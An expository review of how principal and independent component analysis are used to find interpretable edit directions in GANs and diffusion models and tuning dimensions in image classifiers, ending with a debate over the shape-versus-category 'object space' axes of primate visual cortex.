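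*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes a generative adversarial network (GAN) as two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator classifies images from a mixture of real training images and generated ones as real or fake. Training improves the discriminator's classifications and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. After training, the generator produces a new image for each new z.

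### Why PCA finds nothing in the random input

The entries of z usually come from independent normal distributions with equal variance. The covariance matrix of z is then σ²I, so PC1 is arbitrary, as it was for two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. With a million samples of 512 standard normal numbers, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.96 to 1.05, only because of sampling error.

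Directions in z can still differ in their effect on the image, because the generator's layers stretch some directions more than others. Take a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = z₁ + 2z₂.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, the outputs have the covariance matrix [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Their variance is 9 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1 along (1, −1)/√2, so PCA of the outputs identifies the direction that the layer amplifies. PCA of the inputs can't identify it because their variance is the same in every direction.

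### Components of StyleGAN's intermediate vectors

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, whose intermediate vector w is a convenient place to run PCA. An eight-layer mapping network computes w from the input vector z, and both vectors have 512 entries. An 18-layer synthesis network then builds the image from a constant starting array, with two layers for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. At each layer, w sets the scale and offset of every channel.

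Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random z vectors, computed w for each and ran PCA on the results. This took about two minutes on a fast desktop computer and required no labelled images. To edit an image, they used

w′ = w + Vx,

where the columns of V are the principal components and x holds the slider settings, all zero at the start. Because the components are orthonormal, changing one entry of x changes only one of the image's coordinates. To move an image two standard deviations along PC2, a user sets the second entry of x to twice PC2's standard deviation and leaves the others at zero. The synthesis network then renders the edited image.

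### Carrying components back to z in BigGAN

BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen class, has no equivalent of w, so Härkönen and colleagues held the class fixed and ran PCA on the output of the first linear layer. But BigGAN also feeds z directly into later layers, so they needed to find the change in z corresponding to each component.

They found it by linear regression on a fresh set of random z vectors. If xⱼ is the coordinate of sample j along a component, the matching direction u in z minimises

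Σⱼ ‖u xⱼ − zⱼ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = Σⱼ xⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ xⱼ². In the two-input example, the coordinate along PC1 is x = 3(z₁ + z₂)/√2, which has variance 9, and the regression gives u ≈ (0.24, 0.24). Moving one standard deviation (3) along PC1 changes z by about (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 and which the layer stretches to length 3. Moving one standard deviation along PC2 also changes z by a length of 1, but the layer leaves that length unchanged.

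If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, the edit is z′ = z + Ux. For a purely linear layer with an isotropic input, singular value decomposition of the layer's weight matrix gives the same directions without any samples.

Linearity may also explain why Härkönen and colleagues found identical components for the BigGAN classes they tested. If the class only adds a constant to the layer's output, centring the data removes that constant. One component zoomed in or out for every class they tried. Later components could differ in meaning between classes. For example, one that made images bluer suggested winter for some classes and night for others.

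### Edits restricted to a range of layers

Many components change several things at once. Härkönen and colleagues could often separate these changes by applying a component to only some layers of the synthesis network.

StyleGAN's layers control different kinds of detail. Karras and colleagues generated images using the latent vector w from one face for some layers and from another face for the rest. Layers with 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids controlled pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 affected smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly affected colour and texture.

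In the face model that Härkönen and colleagues used, PC2 changed both head rotation and apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation. PC5 changed lighting together with age and hairstyle, but left mostly the lighting change when they skipped the first five layers. PC11, applied to the eighth and ninth layers, controlled hair colour. (Their own labels are one lower because they count components and layers from zero.)

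"GANSpace: Discovering Interpretable GAN Controls" (2020) also describes control of BigGAN similar to that of StyleGAN, obtained by changing the latent vector z that each layer receives. BigGAN is not trained with different inputs at different layers, and the paper reports that its controls are more entangled than StyleGAN's, meaning that one control changes more attributes at once. The paper still identifies edits for the lushness of foliage, the cloudiness of the sky and the time of day.

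The cleanest edits therefore depend not only on PCA but also on the generator's architecture and on a person choosing the component and layers by trying sliders. An 18-layer network has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 20 components alone give 3,420 candidate edits. The published examples show that clean edits exist, but they don't show how common they are.

Sliders also work only within a limited range. For the first ten or so components, images became unrealistic beyond about two standard deviations from the mean. A slider for face roundness, which applied PC38 to the first five layers, worked up to 20 standard deviations in either direction. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so moving 20 standard deviations along one of them can be a modest distance in w.

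### What the leading components control

Härkönen and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint. Later components changed the object's appearance, the background and fine details. In the face model, the first 100 of 512 components explained 85% of the variance in w, the first 200 explained 92.5%, and the first 400 explained 98.5%. This variance is more concentrated than in a 1/n spectrum, like the one reported for mouse visual cortex, where the first 100 of 512 components would explain only 76%.

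To see what the later components add, the team kept only the first K coordinates of each w, set the others to their means and rendered the result. With K = 100, the images kept nearly all the overall details of the faces. The remaining 412 components made small adjustments to shape and tone.

Another test used StyleGAN2, an improved StyleGAN, trained on cats. Fixing the first eight principal-component coordinates and randomizing the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Randomizing the first eight and fixing the rest changed the pose and camera angle but kept the colours and general appearance. The team repeated both procedures with eight random directions for comparison. Fixing these eight left almost everything free to change, and randomizing them changed almost nothing.

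The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because eight random directions out of 512 contain on average only 1.6% of the variance, much less than the first eight components. Randomizing them should therefore have a small effect whatever they represent. Härkönen and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they scaled up individual random directions until their effects were visible. Each direction still mixed pose with appearance. This shows that PCA orders the variation better than random axes do, but another method could do better still.

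In some models, the components separated geometry from style less clearly. For datasets of carefully aligned photographs, such as faces, the first few components often changed style as well as geometry, and randomizing them could change a person's identity.

### Entanglement and correlations in the training images

Applying edits to only some layers did not prevent every unwanted change. Making a car look sportier also put it on a more open road, and making it look more family-oriented put it in woods or on city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that these backgrounds reflect marketing photographs. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth, and pushing a face far towards the masculine end of a slider could add a microphone.

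A correlation in the training images is enough to produce this, even if the generator gives each attribute its own direction. Suppose sportiness and the openness of the road lie along perpendicular directions in w, each with variance 1. If their correlation is 0.6, the covariance matrix is

[[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

PC1 is then (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.6, and moving along it makes the car sportier and the road more open. Moving along PC2, which has variance 0.4, increases one attribute and decreases the other. To change only the sportiness, a user must move equally far along both components. PCA has therefore mixed two attributes that were separate in w.

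Correlations can also affect the generator itself. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set without long-haired men. The generator must produce each combination of attributes about as often as it occurs in the training data, so no part of z should produce the missing one. But z has a fixed distribution without gaps, so the map from z to attributes must bend, and straight lines in z no longer change one attribute at a time. The distribution of w is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending.

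The edits could not produce some combinations of attributes. In the face model, an edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child, and makeup edits had little or no effect on male faces. Combining a "masculine" edit with an age edit worked, except that it could not produce a masculine-looking little boy. A slider's effect thus depends on the starting image, although its direction in w stays the same.

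Even when attributes are independent, PCA can entangle them if their directions are not perpendicular, as in the two-neuron example with a stimulus and time, or if their variances are nearly equal.

Methods that use labels avoid some of these problems because they search for a specified attribute. Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with those that earlier researchers had found using labelled images or trained classifiers. Many looked similar, but the PCA edits tended to be slightly more entangled. PCA also found edits that nobody had thought to label.

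### Independent components instead of principal ones

Entanglement is a reason to try ICA, which doesn't require orthogonal directions and seeks coordinates that are independent as well as uncorrelated. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in the GANSpace procedure and tested it on StyleGAN2 faces. With 100 independent components, they judged the edits much less entangled than those from PCA. They also found controls for weight, brightness and background that they had not found with PCA.

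Their numerical comparison used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a classifier's activations on two sets of images. They generated 1,000 faces, applied one randomly chosen edit to each and measured the distance between the original and edited sets. For the smaller of two ranges of edit strength, the FID was 25.3 with PCA, 25.5 with 20 independent components and 20.1 with 100.

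A lower FID does not establish that the edits are less entangled, because an edit that changed nothing would leave the two sets identical and get the best score. The comparison also used 500 principal components, so the number of directions differed as well as the method. The evidence for less entanglement is therefore the visual comparison, which depends on the researchers' own judgement.

ICA also had a small advantage in the other generator Palaev and colleagues tried, a lightweight GAN. The FID was 20.4 for PCA and 20.4 or 20.9 for ICA, depending on the number of components, and adding components reduced entanglement only slightly. The researchers attribute this to a lack of independent components in the layer they analysed.

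The result for StyleGAN2 is somewhat surprising given measurements from the original study. Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of w were already nearly independent. Knowing one coordinate provided at most 0.3 bits of information about another, while specifying a coordinate at their measurement precision took 6.9 to 8.7 bits. The coordinates were also nearly normally distributed. If coordinates are independent and exactly normal, any rotation of them after rescaling to equal variance gives another independent set, so ICA has no unique answer. ICA must therefore rely on small departures from normality. Independent coordinates in w also need not correspond to single visual attributes, which is what a user wants from a slider.

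*OptGAN* (2022) applies independent component analysis (ICA) to the weights of a text-to-image GAN, with an added constraint that keeps the directions orthogonal. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) applies both PCA and ICA to embeddings of face photographs produced by CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and then transfers the directions to StyleGAN. It reports that the later principal components gave no meaningful edits.

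### PCA inside diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for generating images from text. They start from random noise, which a network called a denoiser removes over a series of steps. The starting noise is uniform in all directions, like z, so researchers again had to look for structure elsewhere.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied PCA to activations in the denoiser's bottleneck, the layer with the smallest grid. In their face model, this layer has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 activations at each denoising step. They ran a separate PCA for each step, treating each channel at each position as its own dimension. To make an edit, they chose a component number, such as PC1, and added each step's version of that component to the activations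 at that step.

Several components controlled pose, smile, age or apparent gender. Moves of the same length in random directions caused only minor changes, and longer ones damaged the image. This comparison is better matched than the one with eight random directions in the cat model, because it keeps the size of the move the same.

Haas and colleagues found only one local change with PCA, smiling, and did not find others such as closing the eyes. To find more, they ranked directions in the bottleneck by how much they affected the denoiser's output for a single image, instead of by variance. This method found edits that opened the eyes or raised the eyebrows.

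Components from models of churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret than those from the face model. One likely reason is that when every grid position has its own axes, a component describes a pattern in fixed places. Eyes and mouths occupy nearly the same places in every aligned portrait, but the positions of doors and windows vary between images.

In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and applied PCA to the images' CLIP embeddings rather than to the model's activations. The resulting components cannot be added directly to the activations, which lie in a different space. For each component, the researchers therefore trained a small adapter, a set of changes to the model's weights that moves the CLIP embedding of the output along that component.

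In a user study, people judged sets of images made with these sliders to be more diverse than the base model's 72% of the time. The number of useful components depended on the prompt. The 50th component for "person" had about as much variation as the 20th for "waterfalls". Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's biases affect which sliders the method finds, because CLIP supplies the axes.

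Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, object that such axes may omit variations that CLIP represents poorly and include some that the diffusion model cannot produce. They instead start with pairs of images generated from the same prompt. For each pair, they add noise to one image and calculate how to change the embedding of a word in the prompt so that the model's prediction moves towards the other image. This gives a gradient, a direction in the space of word embeddings. They apply PCA to 10,000 such gradients and add the resulting components to the word's embedding.

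They checked the method on a small diffusion model of coloured shapes, for which they knew the right answer. Squares varied only in their three colour values, and PCA recovered 96% of the corresponding three-dimensional subspace. For circles, which varied in six ways, the recovered subspace covered 97% of the true one, but only 73% of the recovered subspace lay within the true one. This figure was low because they estimated eight dimensions instead of six, and at most six eighths, or 75%, of an eight-dimensional subspace can fit within a six-dimensional one.

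In a large text-to-image model, moving the embedding of "cat" along these directions produced an average perceptual change of 0.230, compared with 0.068 for random vectors of the same length. Skierś and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the gradients, which rebuilds each gradient from a few entries of a learned dictionary. They used directions from both methods to restore variety to a faster copy of the model that produced repetitive images. The sparse autoencoder brought the outputs closer to those of the original model than PCA did for all five concepts tested. For dogs, the FID was 25.1 with the autoencoder and 33.0 with PCA, but for cars the difference was 0.2.

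Local edits remain difficult when PCA covers the whole representation at once. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) studied an encoder that converts a photograph of a person into several identity tokens, lists of numbers that guide a text-to-image model. Some tokens mainly describe one part of the face. Treating all tokens as one long vector suited global changes, but changing a single token often had too little effect, so they also worked with groups of tokens. To find the group for the lips, for example, they pasted another person's lips onto a photograph and noted which tokens changed most. As with StyleGAN's layers, local edits are possible because the network divides information among its parts, and the researcher has to choose the right part before applying PCA.

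The methods differ in what PCA analyses and in how a component becomes an edit:

| Network | What PCA analyses | How a component becomes an edit |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (2020) | Intermediate vectors w | Add it to w at some or all layers |
| BigGAN (2020) | Output of the first linear layer | Find the matching direction in z by regression |
| Diffusion model of faces (2023) | Bottleneck activations, separately at each step | Add it to the bottleneck at each step |
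| Text-to-image diffusion model (2025) | CLIP embeddings of generated images | Train an adapter that shifts the embedding along it |
| Text-to-image diffusion model (2026) | Gradients for a word's embedding | Add it to the word's embedding |
| Personalization encoder (2026) | Identity tokens, together or in groups | Add it to the chosen tokens |

Only the analyses of StyleGAN, BigGAN, bottlenecks and identity tokens apply PCA to a network's own activations. The 2025 sliders reflect how images vary according to CLIP, and the 2026 gradients reflect how the model responds to changes in a word. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) takes its directions from eigenvectors of a diffusion model's weights and needs no samples.

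### Rendering a move along a component

*SCALEX* (2025) points out that people must inspect the directions PCA finds in diffusion models to give them a meaning, which limits large-scale use. Gandikota and colleagues used a language model to label each slider from pairs of images. Both people and language models can label components because a generator turns a move along a component into an image. If the head turns and little else changes, the viewer can see what the component controls for that image. The change also shows that the later layers respond to the component.

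An image classifier's later layers turn activations into scores for classes such as "husky" or "sports car", rather than into an image as in a GAN. Moving the activations along a component may raise the "husky" score, but researchers can't tell from the score whether the component represents fur, pointed ears or snow. They therefore need other ways to visualize a classifier's components.

One option is to attach a generator to a pretrained vision model. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) finds directions in the vision model's embeddings by singular value decomposition, moves an embedding along one of them and renders the result with a diffusion model. The picture then depends on both networks. If husky photographs usually contain snow, the diffusion model may add snow even when the direction represents only the dog.

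## Working out what changes along each component of an image classifier, 2020 onward

In an image classifier, a principal component is a list of weights, one for each channel of a layer. For a layer with 192 channels, PC1 is a list of 192 numbers that might begin 0.11, −0.03, 0.20. A researcher can look up what the channels with the largest weights respond to, but many channels have no simple description. *Feature Visualization* shows one neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, so a large weight on that neuron could relate to animals or to cars.

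A PCA component need not have a simple description. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that PCA chooses components to minimise reconstruction error, not to be meaningful, and calls their lack of human interpretability a major bottleneck.

### From preferred images to tuning dimensions

Researchers already had a way to picture what a single neuron responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, defines activation maximization as the search for the image

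x* = arg max aᵢ(x),

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for image x. An optimizer starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the activation. To apply this to a component v, one replaces aᵢ(x) with the dot product of v and the layer's activation vector.

The result is a picture of one extreme of a component, but the researcher wants to know what changes from one end to the other. Neuroscientists call a stimulus attribute a tuning dimension if it accounts for much of the activation variance of a group of neurons. Finding these dimensions in living brains has usually taken decades of trial and error, because recordings are slow and expensive.

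A few researchers had found tuning dimensions in networks by hand. Carter and colleagues, in their activation atlas, flattened the activations of one InceptionV1 layer onto a two-dimensional map and found three paths across it. The number of pieces of fruit changed along one path, the number of people along another, and the blur of foliage along the third. Other researchers found that the angle of a curve explained the responses of a whole family of curve-detecting neurons. Dey and colleagues wanted a method that would find such attributes automatically, without reducing the layer to two dimensions.

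### Sampling a component and optimizing an image for each point

Dey and colleagues start from the activation matrix described earlier, with one row for each of a million ImageNet images, though they suspect that far fewer images would be enough. They fit PCA, ICA or another method to this matrix and treat each resulting dimension as a candidate tuning dimension.

They then take 32 evenly spaced points along one dimension, from the lowest coordinate observed in the data to the highest, and apply the inverse transformation to each. For PCA this gives

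a = μ + tv,

where t is the coordinate along the component v and every other coordinate is zero. At t = 0 the point is the mean activation vector, and the positive and negative ends represent opposites. ICA, like demixed PCA, has separate decoder and encoder directions, and the sampled points lie along the encoder.

Each point is still a list of numbers, so the next step is to find an image that produces it. If bᵢⱼ(I) is the activation vector of image I at grid position (i, j), the optimizer looks for

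I* = arg max (1/wh) Σᵢⱼ (a · bᵢⱼ(I)) / (‖a‖ ‖bᵢⱼ(I)‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the target and the actual activation vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging over all positions favors an image that produces the target everywhere, so the result tends to be a repeating texture. Dey and colleagues also tried matching the target at a single position but found those images harder to interpret.

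When the optimizer adjusted pixels directly, the results looked like noise. To produce a recognisable image, Dey and colleagues represented it as a sum of waves, scaled so that all frequencies had the same energy, and applied a small random geometric distortion at every step. Both techniques came from earlier work on single neurons.

Finally, a person looks at the row of images and names the attribute that changes. This takes about two minutes per component, or more than six hours for all the components of a layer with 192 channels.

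Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors from the origin and ignores their lengths. This affects how to read these rows, because equal steps along a component need not produce equal changes in the target. In the two-neuron example with mean (5, 2), adding 3 to both neurons moves the point along PC1 to (8, 5), which turns the vector by about 10 degrees. Adding another 3 to both gives (11, 8) and turns it by only 4 degrees more. If the mean were (5, 5), all points along PC1 on the positive side of the origin would have the same direction, so the optimizer would have the same target each time. A component that mainly measures how strongly the whole layer responds could therefore look as if nothing changes along it.

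Dey and colleagues tried spacing the points so that equal numbers of observed activations fell between neighbours, but most activations were at or near zero, so most of the pictures looked alike. Spacing the points evenly shows more change because it gives more room to rare values. For a million coordinates with a normal distribution, the extremes lie nearly five standard deviations from the mean. If 32 evenly spaced points covered that full range, about 20 would fall in the outer parts that contain only 5% of the images, so most of the pictures would be of little use for understanding a typical photograph.

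### A test with known answers

To check whether the method finds the right attributes, Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer for which they knew them. It consisted of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and angle. A Gabor filter multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped window:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

where x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by an angle θ. The wavelength λ sets the width of the stripes, and 1/λ is their frequency. The phase ψ shifts the stripes under the window, which can swap a dark-to-light edge for a light-to-dark one. The window had a fixed size (σ = 2) and a round shape (γ = 1).

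The human visual system and trained convolutional networks contain similar filters in their early stages. The artificial filter bank copied the number, size and spacing of the Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer, each of which covers 7 × 7 pixels. The frequencies (0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel), angles (0 to 90 degrees) and phases (−90 to 90 degrees) were drawn at random. A successful method should therefore find frequency, angle and phase as the three tuning dimensions.

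PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether it used three components or six. Independent component analysis (ICA) found all three attributes in both cases. Non-negative matrix factorization found none, and the images along its dimensions barely changed. Locally linear embedding, a method designed to unfold curved surfaces, also found none. Its images differed greatly from point to point but showed no visible pattern.

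Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be orthogonal, while those of ICA need not be. Part of this explanation fits how the software works. By default, scikit-learn's ICA routine first reduces the data to the requested number of principal components, then looks for independent directions among them. With three components, PCA and ICA would therefore have described the same three-dimensional subspace, which contained the angle even though none of PCA's axes showed it clearly.

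Besides orthogonality, nearly equal variances in two components could also explain the result, because they would leave PCA's axes almost arbitrary. The published test used a single filter bank. Repeating it on a second bank with different random filters would help to tell these explanations apart, since variances that were nearly equal by chance should not recur every time.

### Attributes recovered from InceptionV1

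The true attributes of a trained network are unknown, so Dey and colleagues based their expectations on an earlier study that had sorted InceptionV1's early neurons into families by hand. The first layer, conv2d0, contains Gabor neurons, colour-contrast neurons and some that the earlier study left uncategorised. They expected the Gabor neurons to yield the same three attributes as in the artificial bank, and the colour-contrast neurons to yield four pairs of opposing colours. They expected the same seven attributes in the second layer, conv2d1. They then fitted PCA and ICA with 16 components each.

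| Expected attribute | PCA, first layer | ICA, first layer | PCA, second layer | ICA, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe frequency | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Stripe angle | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Stripe phase | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Green/purple contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Orange/blue contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Green/red contrast | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
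| Blue/red contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |

ICA found all seven attributes in both layers, while PCA found five in the first and six in the second. For example, vertical stripes became narrower along the first ICA component of the first layer, and dark-to-light edges turned into light-to-dark ones along the sixth.

In the artificial test, PCA found frequency and missed angle, but in the first layer of InceptionV1 it found angle and missed frequency. The requirement that axes be orthogonal may have caused both misses, but it doesn't predict which attribute PCA will miss. That depends on the variances and correlations in the particular layer.

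The comparison measures only how many expected attributes appear somewhere among the 16 components. It doesn't count the components that showed something unexpected or nothing recognisable, so a method could get a perfect score and still leave most of its components unexplained. The second layer also contains neurons for hatched textures and multiple colours, for which Dey and colleagues made no predictions.

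### Labels and confirmation bias

The ticks in the table depend on what a person saw in a row of pictures. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that an observer is more likely to notice a change they already expect. They published every row they labelled so that readers could disagree.

The list of expected attributes also influenced the method, because Dey and colleagues checked results against it when comparing variations of their procedure. Some success on that list is therefore unsurprising. The artificial bank gives stronger evidence because its attributes were known for certain, although the same people still judged the pictures.

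Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that methods built on intuition can create an illusion of progress. Their case studies include methods that interpret single neurons. Interpretations of principal components have the same problem if they are still judged by whether a picture looks right.

Labelling random directions would be a useful control. A random direction in the first layer raises the activity of some Gabor neurons and lowers that of others, so the stripes in the pictures will probably change in some way, and an observer looking for a change in angle may well find one. If random directions received as many ticks as principal components, we would learn little about PCA from the ticks. Another control would be to have people who don't know the expected attributes describe the pictures. The later paper by the same team came closer to this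 with a user study, in which people recognised the correct order of the pictures more often for components than for neurons.

Labelling is harder in deeper layers. Neurons there respond to more complex and varied things, so Dey and colleagues had no clear list of attributes to expect and left those layers to future work.

### Real image patches in place of optimized ones

Dey's 2021 thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, extended the approach to every layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. A simpler way of producing the pictures made this possible. Dey, Taylor and colleagues published the developed version in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), along with an online viewer.

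The new method still samples points between the observed minimum and maximum along a component. For each point, it searches a collection of real images for the few patches whose activation vectors lie nearest. Each patch is the size of the layer's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the activations at one grid position. In early layers the field is a small square, and in the fully connected layers it is the whole image. The viewer covers principal components and neurons in AlexNet, and principal components in two residual networks and a vision transformer.

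The search minimises the Euclidean distance between activation vectors, not the angle between them. Two vectors with the same direction but different lengths are now different targets, so a component that measures overall activation strength no longer has to look constant.

This approach also isolates a component better than a search for the patches that activate it most. Because the components are orthonormal, the squared distance from an activation vector to the target μ + tv₁ is

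(a′₁ − t)² + a′₂² + a′₃² + … ,

where a′₁, a′₂ and so on are the coordinates of the activation vector along the components. The first term asks for the right coordinate along PC1. The others penalise any deviation from the mean along the remaining components.

Suppose one patch has coordinates (10, 9) along the first two components and another has (8, 0.5). A search for the highest activation along PC1 returns the first patch, but that patch is also extreme along PC2, so the viewer can't tell which component accounts for what it shows. A search for the patch nearest to (8, 0) returns the second, which is 0.5 away, while the first is 9.2 away. A row of patches chosen this way should vary mostly along PC1.

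The same formula shows a drawback when a layer has hundreds of components. Suppose the total variance is 100 and PC1 accounts for 10 of it. The target point three standard deviations along PC1 is then at t ≈ 9.5. A patch with exactly this coordinate and typical values on the other components has a squared distance of about 90. A patch with a PC1 coordinate of only 4, and other squared coordinates that sum to 40, has a squared distance of about 70, so it is selected instead. The patches at the ends of a row may therefore be much less extreme than the points they illustrate. A larger collection of images reduces this problem, and printing each patch's actual coordinate would make it visible.

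Researchers disagree about whether real or optimized images are the better guide. *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018) finds optimization more useful, arguing that patches from a dataset can hint at what a neuron responds to but that their common features can be hard to identify. It acknowledges that natural-looking images are hard to obtain for deep layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also prefers optimized images, because they make the link between a group of similar images and the features in them more explicit.

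Patches from real photographs often can't separate features that occur together. Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, so a row of patches can't show whether a component depends on the eyes or on the whole face. An optimized image could in principle contain eyes alone, but images optimized for modern networks often contain repetitive patterns and irrelevant details, so they don't always resolve the ambiguity. A label is more convincing when it fits both kinds of image.

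### Points that no natural image produces

Both methods illustrate points on a straight line through the mean, and the layer may never produce activations near some of them. For instance, the four activation vectors that formed an L-shape after ReLU earlier, (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), have a mean of (0.75, 0.75). Both neurons are active at the mean, although no image activates both. PC1 runs along (1, −1)/√2. At its highest observed coordinate, the point on the line is (1.75, −0.25), which a ReLU layer cannot output because its second value is negative.

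The two methods treat such points differently. For the mean, the optimizer searches for an image that activates both neurons equally, and it may produce one by combining two things that never occur together in photographs. The image would then suggest a smooth transition between the ends of the component, even though the data have a gap there. The nearest-patch method instead returns patches with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally close to the mean. A viewer who sees this mixture may wrongly conclude that the component has no clear meaning near its middle.

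The real patch with activations (2, 0) is the nearest to the end point (1.75, −0.25) and is a sensible illustration of it. The optimizer can match the direction only approximately. The later version of the method avoids this problem by sampling activations before the nonlinearity, where they can be negative, but it doesn't close gaps in the middle of the data.

Researchers could detect such gaps by measuring the distance from the target to the nearest patch. In the example, this distance is 0.35 at the end of the component and 0.79 at the mean, so the nearest patch represents the average point less well than the extreme one. In a real layer, researchers could compare this distance with the usual distance between neighbouring activation vectors. If the distance to the nearest patch is much larger, the picture shows an extrapolation.

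### Two components as a map of monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also used a network's principal components to describe the brain. Bao and colleagues (2020) ran PCA on fc6, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, and used the first two components as the axes of an "object space". Every picture of an object has two coordinates in this space, even if no one can name the object.

According to Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2025), in *Mapping object space dimensions*, Bao and colleagues interpreted one of these axes as running from animate to inanimate objects and the other from stubby to spiky shapes. Faces are animate and stubby, while bodies with outstretched limbs are animate and spiky.

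The two axes divide the space into four quadrants. In the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that deals with whole objects, Bao and colleagues found four networks of regions, each of which preferred objects from one quadrant. Neuroscientists already knew two of these networks as the face patches and the body patches. The map appeared at three successive stages, each less dependent on viewing angle than the last. Two components of an image classifier could thus together explain regions that researchers had discovered separately.

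Other laboratories have used the same axes. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) placed 1,593 object images in this space and plotted each recorded cell's preferred axis, the direction in which its response increases fastest. Suppose a cell fires at a rate of 20 + 3x₁ − 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are an image's coordinates. Its preferred axis is (3, −4)/5, and moving an image along (4, 3) leaves its response unchanged. The tree shrew is a small non-primate mammal, but its cells also preferred different sectors of the space, including the one with faces.

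*High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) located the four networks again in two monkeys. The two animate networks overlapped with stripes of cortex that responded more strongly to animals, and the inanimate networks lay below them, as expected. But the four networks did not account for the gaps between the stripes. The study's map had 25 feature dimensions, and a two-dimensional map would leave out details like these gaps.

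### Whether the second axis is shape or category

Bao and colleagues had the same labelling problem as Dey and colleagues, and critics have focused on the stubby–spiky axis. According to Kidder and colleagues, the pictures mainly used to identify the axes mixed up shape and category. Faces appeared only in the stubby animate quadrant and bodies mostly in the spiky animate one, so an axis separating faces from bodies would look the same as one separating stubby animals from spiky ones.

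A human brain-scanning study reviewed by Kidder and colleagues used similar pictures and found responses to all four quadrants. However, the responsive regions largely coincided with known face and body regions, and the map did not clearly repeat as it did in macaques. Because shape and category overlap, the result could reflect either.

Later researchers therefore built a set of 52 images that separates the two. It contains 13 faces, 13 bodies, 13 manufactured objects and 13 natural objects. Each group has six stubby examples, six spiky ones and one in between. The measure of spikiness is

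P² / (4πA),

where P is the perimeter of the object's outline and A is its area. A circle scores 1, a square about 1.27, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide about 3.85.

Brain scans of people viewing these images showed strong effects of category and animacy in object-selective regions but only limited effects of shape. Early visual areas carried more information about shape. The team concluded that shape has no special status in the large-scale organisation of the human visual cortex.

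Other experiments on people support the same conclusion. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, showed people round and elongated animals and tools with similar overall image statistics, but found robust differences between the categories. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (2024) found a stronger average response to elongated objects in only one of the tool-selective regions it examined. Evidence from monkeys is more mixed. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, found that shape similarity explained the responses of inferotemporal neurons better than category membership. So part of the dispute may reflect a difference between species.

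Timing may explain another part of the difference between the brain-scanner and macaque results. Brain scanners measure slow changes in blood flow, while the macaque recordings tracked electrical activity. Kidder and colleagues showed the 52 images to 20 people at a rate of five per second and recorded electrical signals from 64 electrodes on the scalp. They then trained a classifier at each moment to tell stubby from spiky objects, animate from inanimate ones, and the four categories from one another. Information about shape appeared earlier, faded sooner and was weaker than information about animacy and category.

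They also showed silhouettes of the same objects, which keep the outline but not the internal details. Shape then became the main dimension, and information about animacy and category weakened. The macaques had seen both silhouettes and detailed pictures, but some of the objects, such as cameras and wheelchairs, were unfamiliar to them, and they may have known little about these besides their shape.

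These results help explain a strong effect of shape in the macaque recordings, but they don't show that the inferotemporal cortex uses a stubby–spiky axis. Scalp electrodes pick up signals from the whole brain, so the early information about shape may come from early visual areas, where it also appeared in the scans.

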